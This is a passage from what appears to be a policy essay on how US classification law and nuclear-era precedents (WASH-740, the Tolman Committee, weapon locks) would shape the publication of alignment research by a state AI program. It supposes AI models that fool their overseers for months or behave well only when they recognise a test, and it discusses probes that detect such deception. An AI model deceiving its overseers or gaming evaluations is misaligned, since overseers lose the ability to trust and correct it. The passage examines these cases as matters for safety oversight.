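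Officials do not seem to apply the executive order very strictly. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg complained that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications" and slow innovation. An Air Force notice in August had mentioned high error rates and frequent overclassification, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Feinberg's remedy is an AI tool that would eventually become the Pentagon's single reference for original classification decisions. The tool might apply a classification guide more consistently, but it would not correct flaws in the guide itself.

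If an official is unsure whether a paper should be Secret or Top Secret, the order requires the official to classify it as Secret. The public still could not read it, but more outsiders with security clearances could.

The order also forbids officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". Part A would probably not qualify, because it concerns the government's most capable model. A government that had taken over AI development for national security reasons would consider almost everything about that model clearly related to national security. The researcher would have a better chance if they reproduced the result in a small open-weight model and did not mention the program's own systems. That version could well be basic research, but outsiders would not learn from it that the fault also appears in the most capable model, which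 is probably what they would most want to know.

Like the nuclear regulations, the order forbids officials from using secrecy to prevent embarrassment. But if a report showed that the program's model had fooled its overseers for six months, an official could nearly always give a security reason for classifying it too, and the researcher would struggle to prove which reason was decisive. The order has no counterpart to the nuclear rule on health and safety information, so even a bare warning that a model was dangerous would have no special protection from classification.

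### Challenges from inside

If someone authorized to hold classified information believes in good faith that its classification is improper, they are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. The agency must let an impartial official or panel review the challenge and must protect the challenger from retribution. The challenger can then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff.

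The right to challenge classification extends to authorized holders outside the agency, so a cleared outsider who reviewed the program's safety work could contest the secrecy of Part A. This is an advantage of giving outsiders clearances, even when they cannot publish anything themselves.

Few people take a classification challenge as far as the panel. ISOO reported that the panel received one such appeal in fiscal year 2024, from someone at the National Security Agency (NSA). The panel upheld the agency's decision but told it how to mark the document portion by portion. One case cannot show how often challengers deserve to win, and agencies may settle other challenges internally. But a person who disputes the program's secrecy has to go on working there, and a formal ban on retribution doesn't guarantee that they will still get interesting assignments.

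The challenge procedure does not cover documents that require prepublication review. A researcher who wrote up Part A as a journal article could not use the procedure for the manuscript, and would probably do better to challenge the classification of the internal report behind the article.

### Releasing secrets in the public interest

The order has a balancing test for findings that properly meet the conditions for secrecy but that outsiders still badly need. Officials presume that such information needs continued protection, but "in some exceptional cases" the public interest in disclosure may outweigh the damage, and then they should declassify it. The agency head or the senior official responsible for classification decides.

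This is the most promising provision in the order for alignment research, because no other provision lets an official consider what outsiders would do with a finding. If companies were about to release models with the fault described in Part A, the case for telling them would be very strong. Even Part B might qualify if nobody could avoid the fault without knowing which training step caused it.

The test is weak in practice. The order does not define "the public interest," as the Congressional Research Service (2025) points out. The decision is discretionary, and nobody can ask a court to enforce the test. An official of the agency that owns the secret makes the decision, and would be blamed if a rival profited from the release but probably not if an outside company failed to hear about a fault. The order also lets officials weigh benefits only in cases that someone has already recognized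 as exceptional, whereas the undue-risk standard for nuclear data lets them do so in every case.

A release is also hard to undo. An agency can reclassify properly released information only if the agency head approves in writing and the information can be recovered without attracting undue attention. Nobody could recover a paper that way after thousands of people had downloaded it. This helps researchers once a paper is out, but it gives officials another reason to hesitate before releasing it.

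Congress created the Public Interest Declassification Board in 2000 to advise the president on records of extraordinary public interest, including specific records that members of Congress ask about. The board could recommend releasing a safety finding, but it cannot order the release. Its mandate mainly covers the documentary record of national security decisions, so it is poorly suited to handling a warning that engineers need within weeks.

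### Requests from outside

Members of the public can also ask an agency to review a classified document for release, a procedure known as mandatory declassification review. The agency must declassify whatever no longer meets the conditions for secrecy. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to the same interagency panel, whose decisions bind the whole government unless the president overturns them.

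An outside alignment researcher would face several obstacles:

- The request must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it with reasonable effort. An outsider who has never heard of Part A cannot do this.
- The agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, if its existence is itself a secret.
- Intelligence agencies need not accept requests from organizations, or from individuals who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Researchers in London or Toronto would need an American to ask for them.
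- If the agency has reviewed the information in the past two years, it can point to the earlier decision and decline to look again.

The procedure is also far too slow. An agency has a year to make its first decision and 180 days to answer an internal appeal before the requester can take its failure to respond to the panel. The panel can then send the case back to the agency, which has up to another year to respond under the August notice. A requester could easily wait more than two years for a first answer.

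In fiscal year 2024 the panel decided 14 of these appeals, closed 44 that were invalid or withdrawn, and received 34 new ones, with about 1,200 pending. At that rate the backlog would shrink by 24 a year and take around 50 years to clear, but it had not shrunk by August 2026, when ISOO put it at over 1,200. More than half of those appeals were there because an agency had missed a deadline. The appeals decided in fiscal year 2024 included one about American involvement in Laos in 1961 and one about military intelligence on Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War.

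When the panel reaches a decision, it usually releases at least part of the document. Of the 33 documents in those 14 appeals, it released 20 in full and six in part. Agencies must also update their classification guides to reflect the panel's rulings. If the panel decided that a description of a model's misbehavior did not need protection, the program would have to apply that ruling to later papers. A single well-chosen request might therefore be worth making even if the paper was obsolete by the time it was released.

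### Why universities have better protection

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in September 1985, sets a separate policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research, industrial development and product design. If national security requires controlling federally funded fundamental research, the government must use classification, and agencies must consider whether to classify a project before they award the grant or contract. They may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified research except where a statute provides for it.

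If a federal agency funds a professor to study deception in open-weight models and decides at the outset that the work is unclassified, it should not later invent a category of "sensitive" results and demand that the professor withhold them. The university can be fairly certain of this, so the professor can recruit foreign students and promise them publishable theses.

The directive would help the program's own staff much less. Its definition covers research whose results people ordinarily publish, and staff in a secret program ordinarily would not publish theirs. The directive also keeps classification as the proper means of control, which the program would already be using. Staff studying exactly the same question as the professor would have to get their papers through the guide and then prepublication review.

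The university's protection also has limits. An agency can decide before an award that a project should be classified, and the university must then accept the conditions or go without the money. The directive is presidential policy, so a later president can withdraw it. If the state AI program controlled most of the computing power that alignment researchers needed, many of them might have to work on its terms.

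### Prepublication review

Employees given access to highly classified information usually sign an agreement to submit later writing on related subjects for review, and at some agencies the duty lasts for life. The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim in the lawsuit that the book contained classified information, but the Supreme Court held that he had broken his agreement and a duty of trust, and it awarded his profits to the government.

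An alignment researcher can get into trouble over a paper that contains no secrets. Losing the profits would hardly matter, since academic papers rarely earn any, but losing a clearance could end the researcher's career in the program or at any company that worked with it. Researchers who left the program for a university would still be bound by the duty to submit papers for review, and it might cover their work on similar subjects for decades.

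In *Edgar v. Haines*, five former intelligence and military employees argued that the agencies' review rules were too vague, gave reviewers too much discretion and lacked firm deadlines. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that they had standing to sue but upheld the dismissal of their case, finding the review systems reasonable under *Snepp*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

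According to the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the review process, the CIA took about eleven months to review a book by Melvin Goodman, a former analyst, and the Defense Department took about eight months to review Mark Fallon's book on interrogation. These delays are probably longer than average, because both books were critical of the government and both men joined the lawsuit out of unhappiness with the process. A ten-page technical paper should take less time to read, but the reviewer would need to judge whether a training detail could help a rival, and the few people able to judge that would be busy building models.

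Even a few months' delay would be a problem, because researchers elsewhere might release several new models while the manuscript waited. The authors would also have to submit substantial revisions for review. If the reviewer objected to a passage, the authors could negotiate or sue, but they could not use the order's challenge procedure or mandatory declassification review for the manuscript. Courts can examine the agency's reasons, though they tend to defer to the agency on what would damage national security.

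### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private work that the executive order does not. When someone applies for a patent, defense agencies may inspect the application. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. Inventors can seek compensation, and those who break an order can go to prison.

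The Act would affect few alignment researchers, because it depends on a patent application and most of them publish without filing one. American law generally gives inventors a year after their own disclosure to apply, so a university that wanted both a paper and a patent could publish first, leaving little to keep secret by the time it applied.

### A university team finds the same technique

Suppose the program develops a probe that detects when a model is behaving well only because it recognizes a test, and classifies the method as Secret for ten years. Three years later, a university team with private funding and no clearances finds the same method while studying an open-weight model. Its paper would disclose what the government has classified.

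Under the executive order, the team can publish. The order defines information as something the government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. The team's paper is none of these, even though an identical document sits in a government safe. Officials could ask the team to wait, but they would have to persuade a court to grant a prior restraint to force a delay, and they would not have the statute that Judge Warren relied on in the *Progressive* case.

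Small changes to the example make the team's position less secure:

- If a federal grant had paid for the work, the government might argue that the team had produced it for the government. The order also requires grantees who believe that their results need classification to protect them and send them to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. Directive 189 would support the team if the agency had treated the project as unclassified when it made the award.
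- If one of the authors used to work for the program, that author would probably have to submit the paper for review. The reviewer would recognize the probe and object. If the author had supplied the idea from memory, the team would not have rediscovered anything, and publishing the paper would disclose a secret.
- If the university had applied for a patent before publishing, it might receive a secrecy order.

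The team's publication would not by itself make the program's version public. Officials must declassify information once it no longer meets the conditions for secrecy, and a rival would probably gain little from a second description of a published method. Officials might still argue that releasing their version would reveal how the program tests its models. Until they released it, staff could not tell the team whether the probe also worked on the program's largest model.

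If a born-secret rule covered the technique, the team's paper would be secret as soon as it was written. None of the authors would have a clearance, so they would have no right to keep their own draft. They might not realize this, because the guide that listed the technique could also be classified. They could ask the government for a ruling, but they would learn from a refusal that their idea was important, and a careful team would have to ask before circulating almost any new result. If the law copied the nuclear regulations' requirement for a written decision on private work, the team could argue that it was free to publish until an official made one.

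The argument for the born-secret rule is strongest if the team finds, instead of a probe, a training method that makes models both more obedient and much more capable. Such a method could help a rival catch up, and under the executive order the government would have no straightforward way to stop a private team from publishing it. But the rule would delay the rival only if nobody abroad found the method too. The program's own researchers and an unconnected university team would have found it within three years of each other, so a third discovery elsewhere would not be very surprising.

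## Reactor safety research, declassified in the 1950s and withheld in the 1960s

The United States built its first nuclear reactors in secret during the Second World War. By the end of the 1950s it had released nearly everything a company needed to build a civilian one, including much of what its scientists knew about how reactors fail. But in 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, chose not to publish a study of what a large reactor accident might do. The AEC almost certainly never classified the study, so no declassification rule would have made it public.

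### How the Tolman Committee sorted wartime research

In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, asked Richard Tolman, a scientist at Caltech, to draft a policy for releasing the project's research. Scientists wanted more freedom to publish, and contractors wanted the Army to declassify reports on their wartime work, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from OSTI, a Department of Energy office. Tolman's committee of scientists, which included Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, sorted topics into three groups: release at once, release because it would serve the national welfare and long-term security, or keep secret. President Truman approved the scheme in March 1946.

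Quist lists the committee's criteria. Three counted against release: harm to military security, to the American position in international talks, or to patents. Eight counted in favor, six concerning progress in science or technology and two covering information that outsiders already knew or could easily work out. None of the criteria mentioned accidents. A separate group of doctors advised on biology and medicine, and the first guide allowed the release of medical research and health studies as long as they disclosed nothing else that was secret.

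The committee thought there were probably good reasons to control much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years, but that the same control would weaken the country disastrously perhaps twenty years later. Officials who expected superintelligence within five years could read this as an argument for secrecy, because they would care little about the country's scientific strength twenty years later. The argument is weaker for safety findings, because a fault in an AI system could do damage within those five years.

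For the Smyth Report, the official history of the bomb published in August 1945, Tolman and Henry Smyth, who wrote it, had used a more concrete standard. One way for information to meet its third requirement was that fifteen competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. An AI program could apply the same standard, assuming fifteen outside researchers with a university's computers and some open-weight models. Many tests and probes would meet it, but a failure that appears only in the program's largest model would not, even though outsiders could learn about that failure only if the program published it.

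Reviewers had declassified only about 500 documents by the end of 1946, and many scientists outside the project dismissed these as insignificant, according to OSTI. The Army at first refused to release anything that the guide didn't expressly list as unclassified, and it let reviewers use their own judgment only after scientists objected. A larger change followed in 1948, when the AEC let laboratory directors release reports themselves in fields unlikely to contain secrets. In 1949, more than half of the technical papers that AEC laboratories published came out this way, without formal declassification review, according to Quist. A state AI program that wanted its alignment research to reach outsiders would probably achieve more by listing open topics than by reviewing individual papers faster.

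The committee's own reports stayed secret until the 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online*. Until then, the public had only a February 1946 press release summarizing the committee's views.

### The secret worries about Hanford

The AEC's most dangerous reactors in the late 1940s were at Hanford in Washington state, where they made plutonium for bombs. New hazards there alarmed the AEC's safety advisers, the Reactor Safeguard Committee, because a reactor's power might climb out of control and blow the reactor apart. The committee feared a more powerful explosion than anyone had previously imagined, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

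Hanford's design made this plausible. The reactors used graphite to slow neutrons, which sustains the chain reaction, and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, so if a reactor lost its water, more neutrons would be free to split uranium, and the power would rise just when the cooling had failed. Radiation also made the graphite swell, which could bend the channels that held the fuel and control rods.

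The AEC had set up the committee in 1947 to get independent technical advice, according to the American Nuclear Society. Edward Teller, the physicist who later led the campaign for the hydrogen bomb, chaired it. Its members included John Wheeler, a physicist at Princeton, and Abel Wolman, a sanitary engineer at Johns Hopkins. They had security clearances but came from outside the AEC and had no production targets to meet.

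Nobody without a clearance could check their worries. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2002) lists the topics that the government has released since the war. According to that list, the effects of intense radiation on the structure of reactor materials such as graphite were still secret under the 1948 declassification guide. The AEC did not release information on the growth of graphite in its production reactors until 1968, as one of several "items of less sensitive reactor technology". By then some of the Hanford reactors had closed.

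### A siting rule that anyone could check

In March 1950 the committee summarized its work in a report known as WASH-3, which included a simple rule for how much empty land a reactor needed around it:

R = 0.01√P

R is the radius of the exclusion area in miles, and P is the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts. Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, about three times the electricity a power station gets from it. For a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts, P is 3,000,000. The square root of P is about 1,732, and the radius is a hundredth of that, or about 17.3 miles.

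| Thermal power | Radius (miles) | Area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 500 megawatts | 7.1 | 157 |
| 3,000 megawatts | 17.3 | 942 |

The committee assumed that a large part of the reactor's radioactive contents would escape into the open air. People inside the circle might receive a fatal dose, while those outside should receive a smaller one or have time to leave.

The square root follows from assuming that the amount of radioactive material in a reactor is proportional to its power P, and that the dose falls with the square of the distance R as the cloud spreads out. The dose is then proportional to P/R², so keeping it at a fixed limit makes R proportional to √P. The area is therefore proportional to the power, and a power station six times as powerful needs six times as much land.

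The date WASH-3 became public is less clear than its contents, because the Department of Energy gives release dates for topics, not individual documents. Once the rule was public, though, an outsider could test much of it without knowing how to build a reactor.

A meteorologist could question the second assumption. In calm weather, for example, the dose might fall with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. If so, and if the rule is right for a one-megawatt reactor, the radius should grow with P to the power of two-thirds. The 3,000-megawatt reactor would then need about 66 miles instead of 17.3, so the rule could be far too lenient for large reactors.

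An engineer might object that the radius is too large because the reactor would sit inside a strong containment building. If the building held back 99 percent of the radioactive material, the dose would fall by a factor of 100 and the radius by a factor of ten, to 1.7 miles. The question would then be whether the building could survive the accident. To settle that, outsiders would need the building's design and a good account of what happens when a core melts.

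The AEC and the electricity industry sided with the engineer. Power companies wanted reactors close to their customers. The AEC approved the first Indian Point reactor 30 miles from New York City, which reflected its confidence in the containment vessel, according to the American Nuclear Society. That reactor produced about 600 megawatts of heat, so the 1950 rule would have required the area within about 7.7 miles of it to be empty, and the town of Peekskill was well inside that area. In 1959 the AEC proposed formal siting criteria that included an exclusion area. Nuclear industry leaders opposed them, partly because there was little data for setting specific distances, but the AEC adopted siting rules in 1962.

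The AEC also published a method for calculating the distances, including its assumptions about how much radioactive material would escape, so critics could dispute a specific assumption rather than just the result. An AI program could likewise publish the rule it uses to decide when a model is too dangerous to deploy. That would reveal little about how the program built the model, but outsiders would still need test results to know whether the program had applied the rule honestly.

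### BORAX and the Geneva conference

Argonne National Laboratory ran the BORAX experiments in the Idaho desert in 1953 and 1954 to find out what would happen if a small reactor cooled by ordinary water suddenly gained power. Its engineers pulled out a control rod quickly, and the power surged. The water then boiled, and because steam is much worse than liquid water at slowing neutrons, the chain reaction died down on its own. The engineers repeated the test many times with larger surges.

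In July 1954 the experimenters deliberately caused a power surge beyond the reactor's safe limit. The surge melted most of the fuel, and a steam explosion destroyed the reactor and threw debris into the air. It released considerably more energy than they had predicted. The experiments showed outsiders that this type of reactor could limit moderate surges on its own, but that its designers could not yet calculate a severe one accurately.

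Argonne reported the results in August 1955 at the United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in Geneva, for which the United States and other countries released much reactor research. Members of the American safeguards committee also gave a paper there, in which they admitted that no safety system was foolproof, because a great enough fool could defeat any of them.

The BORAX results were good news for companies that hoped to sell water-cooled reactors, but they did not apply to Hanford, where losing water had the opposite effect. A reader who knew only the published experiments might have concluded that boiling made reactors safe in general. This could happen without anyone falsifying data, because the AEC had released the reassuring results about one type of reactor while the troubling results about another were still secret. An AI program could mislead people in the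 same way if it published tests of its commercial models and classified tests of its military ones.

### What the AEC released and when

The declassification list makes it possible to separate what outsiders learned about building reactors from what they learned about their dangers.

| Year | Design and operation | Health and safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Small experimental reactors under 100 kilowatts, in part | Medical research and health studies |
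| 1949 | | Toxicity and the effects of radiation on the body |
| 1950 | Full designs of several small research reactors | Disposal of plant waste, unless the data revealed output or secret processes |
| 1953 | Some data for judging whether power reactors were feasible | |
| 1954 | Making and testing fuel elements | Effects of radiation on reactor components and cooling water |
| 1955 | More feasibility data, fuel for research reactors | |
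| 1956 | Nearly everything about civilian power reactors | |
| 1968 | Nominal power of the Hanford reactors | Graphite growth in production reactors |
| 1971 | | Total krypton and xenon that production sites emitted from that March |
| 1989 | Plutonium output of closed Hanford reactors, 1944–60 | Gas emissions from the same reactors and years |

Information about what radiation does to people was released years before information about how a reactor might expose them to it. The health information was of little use to an enemy, but the information about exposure depended on details of the reactor's materials, fuel and cooling. The chapters on reactors and on health have no entry for accident analysis, so anyone who wanted to publish a hazard study had to show that each technical fact in it fell under some other heading.

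The entries for the Materials Testing Reactor in Idaho illustrate this. In 1953 the AEC released details of its power, its shielding and most of its external cooling system, but withheld the points where a saboteur could do the most damage. It also withheld data on how radiation broke down the cooling water and made it more corrosive, which an engineer would want in order to judge whether the pipes and fuel would last. The AEC released that data in its first declassification of 1954, by which time a reader could have had the details of the cooling system for a year without knowing what might corrode it.

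The figures on gas emissions took much longer to be released. Reactors produce krypton and xenon along with plutonium, and plants release the gases when they dissolve the used fuel. An enemy who knew how much gas had escaped could estimate how much plutonium the United States had made. Officials therefore treated the figures as a production secret, even though they also concerned safety, and people who lived near Hanford in 1944 did not get the official figures until 1989.

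Some entries release failures. In 1963 the AEC declassified the fact that vibrations had occurred in tests of the KIWI-B nuclear rocket, and their cause. Other negative results could be secret. Under the 1950 guidance, the AEC would release the general principles of breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, but not the fact that a particular system would fail to breed. Disclosing that would have saved a rival from trying the system. An AI program might withhold the fact that a safety technique had failed for the same reason, and outside researchers would then waste months on the technique or, worse, rely on it.

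### WASH-740 and the first public estimate of a disaster

Congress wanted private companies to build power reactors, and the companies wanted protection from accident costs that no insurer would fully cover. Before deciding on a limit to the companies' liability, the congressional committee in charge of atomic energy asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory did the study, which the AEC published in March 1957 as WASH-740.

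Its scientists imagined a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts about 30 miles from a city of a million people. They assumed it had run long enough to build up a large stock of radioactive material, and calculated what would happen under different assumptions about the release and the weather. In the mildest case, the containment held and nobody outside died. In the worst, half the radioactive material escaped and the wind carried it towards people. That accident would have killed about 3,400 people, injured 43,000 and caused $7 billion of property damage. Deaths could have occurred up to 15 miles away.

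The siting rule gives a supposedly safe radius of only 7.1 miles for a reactor of that size. WASH-740, the Brookhaven study, estimated that in the worst case people could die more than twice that far away. The two calculations used different assumptions, so the difference does not prove the rule wrong. But because both documents were published, a reader with no clearance could compare the two official estimates and ask why they differed.

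The study was much weaker on how likely such an accident was. The experts who were willing to guess put the chance of a major release between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, the most pessimistic guess and the worst death toll give 3.4 deaths a year, or about one chance in 50 million for each of the 170 million Americans then alive. The most optimistic guess makes the risk 10,000 times smaller. Operating experience could not have shown which guess was right. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000, the industry would have needed about 300,000 reactor-years without such an accident, which is 3,000 years for 100 reactors.

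In September 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the liability for one accident at $560 million, about 8 percent of the study's highest estimate of property damage. People could object to that ratio only because the study was public. Congress had asked for the estimate in order to write the law, and the AEC published it even though it was awkward.

The same Act dealt with a report that the AEC had tried to keep to itself. In 1956 the safeguards committee's successor, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, considered a plan for the Enrico Fermi breeder reactor near Detroit, and found too little information to be sure that it could run there without endangering the public. The AEC allowed construction to begin and at first refused to release the report, which it treated as confidential advice. Congress responded by giving the committee a basis in law and requiring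 that its reports on license applications be public, except for any classified parts. (Some of the Fermi reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.)

### The revision that stayed in the files

By 1964 manufacturers were offering reactors more than six times as powerful as the one in WASH-740. The liability law was due to expire in 1967, and the congressional committee wanted an updated study before renewing it. The AEC again assigned the study to Brookhaven, hoping that seven years of better engineering would make the results more reassuring.

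Larger reactors hold more radioactive material, and Brookhaven's scientists would not assume that the containment building would survive a melted core. Their worst case in the 1960s was as many as 45,000 deaths, about thirteen times the 1957 figure, and one draft compared the area that such a disaster might affect to Pennsylvania. Better safety systems probably made an accident less likely, but nobody could prove by how much, so the AEC had no credible low probability to present alongside the death toll.

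The AEC discussed the results with industry representatives, who did not want them published. In June 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the congressional committee that a major accident was now even less likely, but that its consequences could be greater than those in the earlier study. He gave no death toll. The AEC never issued a finished report, and Congress renewed the liability law later that year.

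The AEC had a defensible reason to hesitate, because the figures described an extreme case without a probability and newspapers would have printed the 45,000 without the qualifications. But WASH-740 had the same defect, and the AEC had published it. The AEC could have released the new study and stated its own doubts about the method. Outside engineers could then have worked on the containment problem and ways to estimate probabilities. The AEC did not commission a full study of accident probabilities until the 1970s. The American Nuclear Society describes that study, published in 1975, as the culmination of decades of technical and political dilemmas.

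The drafts and minutes came out in 1973, when critics of nuclear power demanded them under the Freedom of Information Act. The work had ended about eight years earlier, and by then American companies had ordered well over a hundred large reactors. Nobody could have used the Act in 1965, because Congress passed it in 1966 and it took effect the following year.

There was no good ground for classifying the revision. In 1956 the AEC had released nearly all information needed for civilian power reactors, and in 1961 it declassified all work that originated in the civilian field for civilian purposes, unless it included secrets from elsewhere. The revision studied an accident at a commercial power station, so the 1961 rule clearly covered it. The AEC also released the papers in response to an ordinary records request, and the reactor chapter of the list shows no decision to declassify them.

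The government has also withheld information for reasons other than security in other cases. Quist recounts that in 1947 and 1948 AEC officials told their classification staff not to declassify records of wartime radiation experiments on people, citing reasons such as public relations, lawsuits and "administrative embarrassment". In a milder case, the Department of Energy marked the 2002 edition of its list of declassification decisions "Official Use Only", a label for unclassified documents that officials do not want to circulate, and released it only after a request under the Freedom of Information Act, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002*. The government's halt to public reports on its AI tests in 2026 may turn out to be another such case.

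Withholding of this kind is in some ways harder to fight than classification. A person with a clearance can formally challenge a classification, but that procedure doesn't apply to a draft that was never classified. Outsiders who know the draft exists can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can often refuse to release internal drafts and advice. An AI program's staff might find it easier to leave an alarming report unfinished than to classify it.

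### Industry drove most of the releases

The AEC rarely gave safety as its reason for releasing reactor information. Its December 1956 guide, which released the most, was primarily meant "to enable industry to design, construct and operate civilian power reactors" (quoted in Quist). The 1953 and 1955 releases covered what companies needed to judge whether power reactors were feasible. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which loosened the test for declassification to one of undue risk, was also meant to help industry. It led to a new "L" clearance, which required only a check of government records, so that companies could read Confidential reactor data before the AEC declassified them.

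Companies that build reactors need to know how they fail, so the government released safety research along with other reactor information. This worked as long as the industry wanted the knowledge. BORAX helped companies by showing that a type of reactor was stable, and WASH-740 helped them by supporting a cap on their liability. The 1965 revision of WASH-740 could only have hurt them.

Military reactors, by comparison, had no commercial industry, and research on them tended to be released once it no longer mattered to the military. Naval reactors work on much the same principles as civilian ones, but the Department of Energy lists only a handful of releases about their cores, most of them minor and decades late. The Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion program, an attempt to build a nuclear-powered bomber, ended in 1961, and the AEC finished declassifying it in 1972. By 1973 the AEC had released all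 the military reactor technology that the armed forces did not use, but it left the policy on naval reactors unchanged.

Fusion is the main exception, because the United States and Britain declassified their research on controlled fusion in the late 1950s, when no company was close to selling a fusion reactor. Fusion reactors turned out to be very difficult to build, and neither government was giving up a usable machine. Both could also show off their work at the second Geneva conference in 1958. A government may therefore release research for prestige or because it needs help with a hard problem, and both reasons could apply to alignment research.

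In 1950, when its other principles did not settle a case, the AEC asked whether a release would help the American program more than a potential enemy's. Benefits to American companies and universities that can use a finding count on the American side. If a state AI program absorbed the companies and employed most of the researchers, few people outside it could use its findings, and officials could conclude that publication mainly helped rivals. They would be overlooking the fact that outsiders also find mistakes, but there would be no lobby to point this out. If private companies kept building powerful models alongside the program, they would badly want its safety findings and might press for their release, as the reactor companies did in the 1950s.

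Commercial interests might also discourage the publication of alignment research, as they did with reactor safety research in 1965. A company that sells AI systems wants to know how they fail, but it may not want its customers to know. A government program with no customers would not face that pressure, although it would still have a budget and a reputation to protect.

Congress was the steadier influence on the AEC. It asked for WASH-740, and in 1957 it required that the independent safeguards committee's reports on reactor license applications be made public. This requirement is a better model for AI than the general releases because it did not depend on anyone's commercial interest. But it covered only those reports, not a study that the AEC had ordered from its own laboratory and then left unfinished. An equivalent law for AI would therefore have to require the program to register each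 safety study when it begins and to account for those it abandons.

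## Sharing the idea of nuclear weapon locks while keeping the design secret

The AEC released reactor research mostly because American companies wanted it. Nuclear weapon locks had no commercial use, but in the early 1960s the United States let the world know that it had physical safeguards against unauthorized use, partly because it wanted the Soviet Union to have them too. It kept the engineering secret, and outside experts were still guessing at it forty years later.

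### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a device in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without a code. The troops who guard the weapon receive the code from their superiors only after the president has authorized them to use the weapon, so a thief or a mutinous crew could not set off a nuclear explosion even if they had it.

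Concern about allies was the original reason for the locks, which also guard against enemy countries, terrorists, and American troops who go rogue or act under pressure, according to Bellovin (2004) in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*. In late 1960, members of Congress touring NATO bases in Europe found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a young American sentry and his rifle to keep them under American control. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave him the options in May 1962, according to the Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe that June.

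The earliest PALs were little more than combination locks on the arming system. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so a thief who could try one every ten seconds would find the right one in about 14 hours on average. Later locks used longer codes and stopped working after a few wrong tries. A thief who gets ten tries at a six-digit code, for example, has one chance in 100,000 of guessing it.

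A thief might instead cut the lock out and wire around it. Designers therefore put later locks deep inside the weapon, and some weapons disable themselves if anyone tampers with them. Bellovin quotes one designer who thought that bypassing the lock should be extremely difficult.

### Why a rival's locks were worth having

A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders would have killed as many Americans as one who was following orders. American leaders might also have mistaken the launch for a deliberate attack and retaliated. Locks on Soviet weapons would have reduced both dangers without making the weapons more accurate or destructive, so the United States had much to gain and little to lose from the Soviet Union having them.

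Defense Department general counsel John McNaughton spoke at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor on 19 December 1962, less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Michigan Daily (1962), the local student newspaper, put the speech on its front page. McNaughton described restraints that the United States had adopted unilaterally. Some were meant to prevent war by miscalculation or limit the damage if war came, and others to prevent war by accident, which included the unauthorized firing of a weapon.

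He divided the safeguards against accidental war into administrative ones ("you may not") and physical ones ("you can not"). The administrative ones included the chain of authority from the president and a rule that at least two responsible people must be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon. A physical safeguard still works if the two people conspire or a third threatens them both, and a Soviet general could have learned this reasoning from the newspaper.

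Historians usually treat McNaughton's speech as the moment when the United States told the Soviet Union about its locks. The Michigan Daily's report does not mention codes or permissive action links, although McNaughton may have said more than the newspaper printed. Either way, the United States could make this disclosure without a treaty, inspectors or a Soviet reply. By contrast, the American demand for on-site inspections to detect underground nuclear tests had helped to delay a test ban for years. William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, defended that demand at the same symposium.

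The drawback was that the United States could not check whether the Soviet Union had acted on the idea. The Soviet Union eventually developed its own locks. But its leaders had strong reasons to keep their own officers from controlling warheads, so they might well have developed them without McNaughton's help.

The technical details stayed secret for much longer. Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160* reproduces a copy of Kennedy's order with parts still removed. In the abstract of his 2004 talk, *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin says only that he will "speculate" about how the locks work.

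### Four layers of information about a safeguard

Separating information about a safeguard into four layers makes the American disclosure easier to understand. The table applies these layers to a weapon lock and to a probe for deception in an AI model. The probe's success rate is invented.

| Layer | Weapon lock | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| That it exists | American weapons have locks | The program checks its models for deception |
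| What it achieves | Nobody can arm the weapon without a code | The probe catches nine in ten planted lies |
| Its principle | The lock blocks arming until someone enters the code, and shuts down after several wrong tries | A small classifier reads the activity inside the network |
| Its design | Circuits, position in the warhead, handling of codes | The classifier's parameters, its training examples, the parts of the network it reads |

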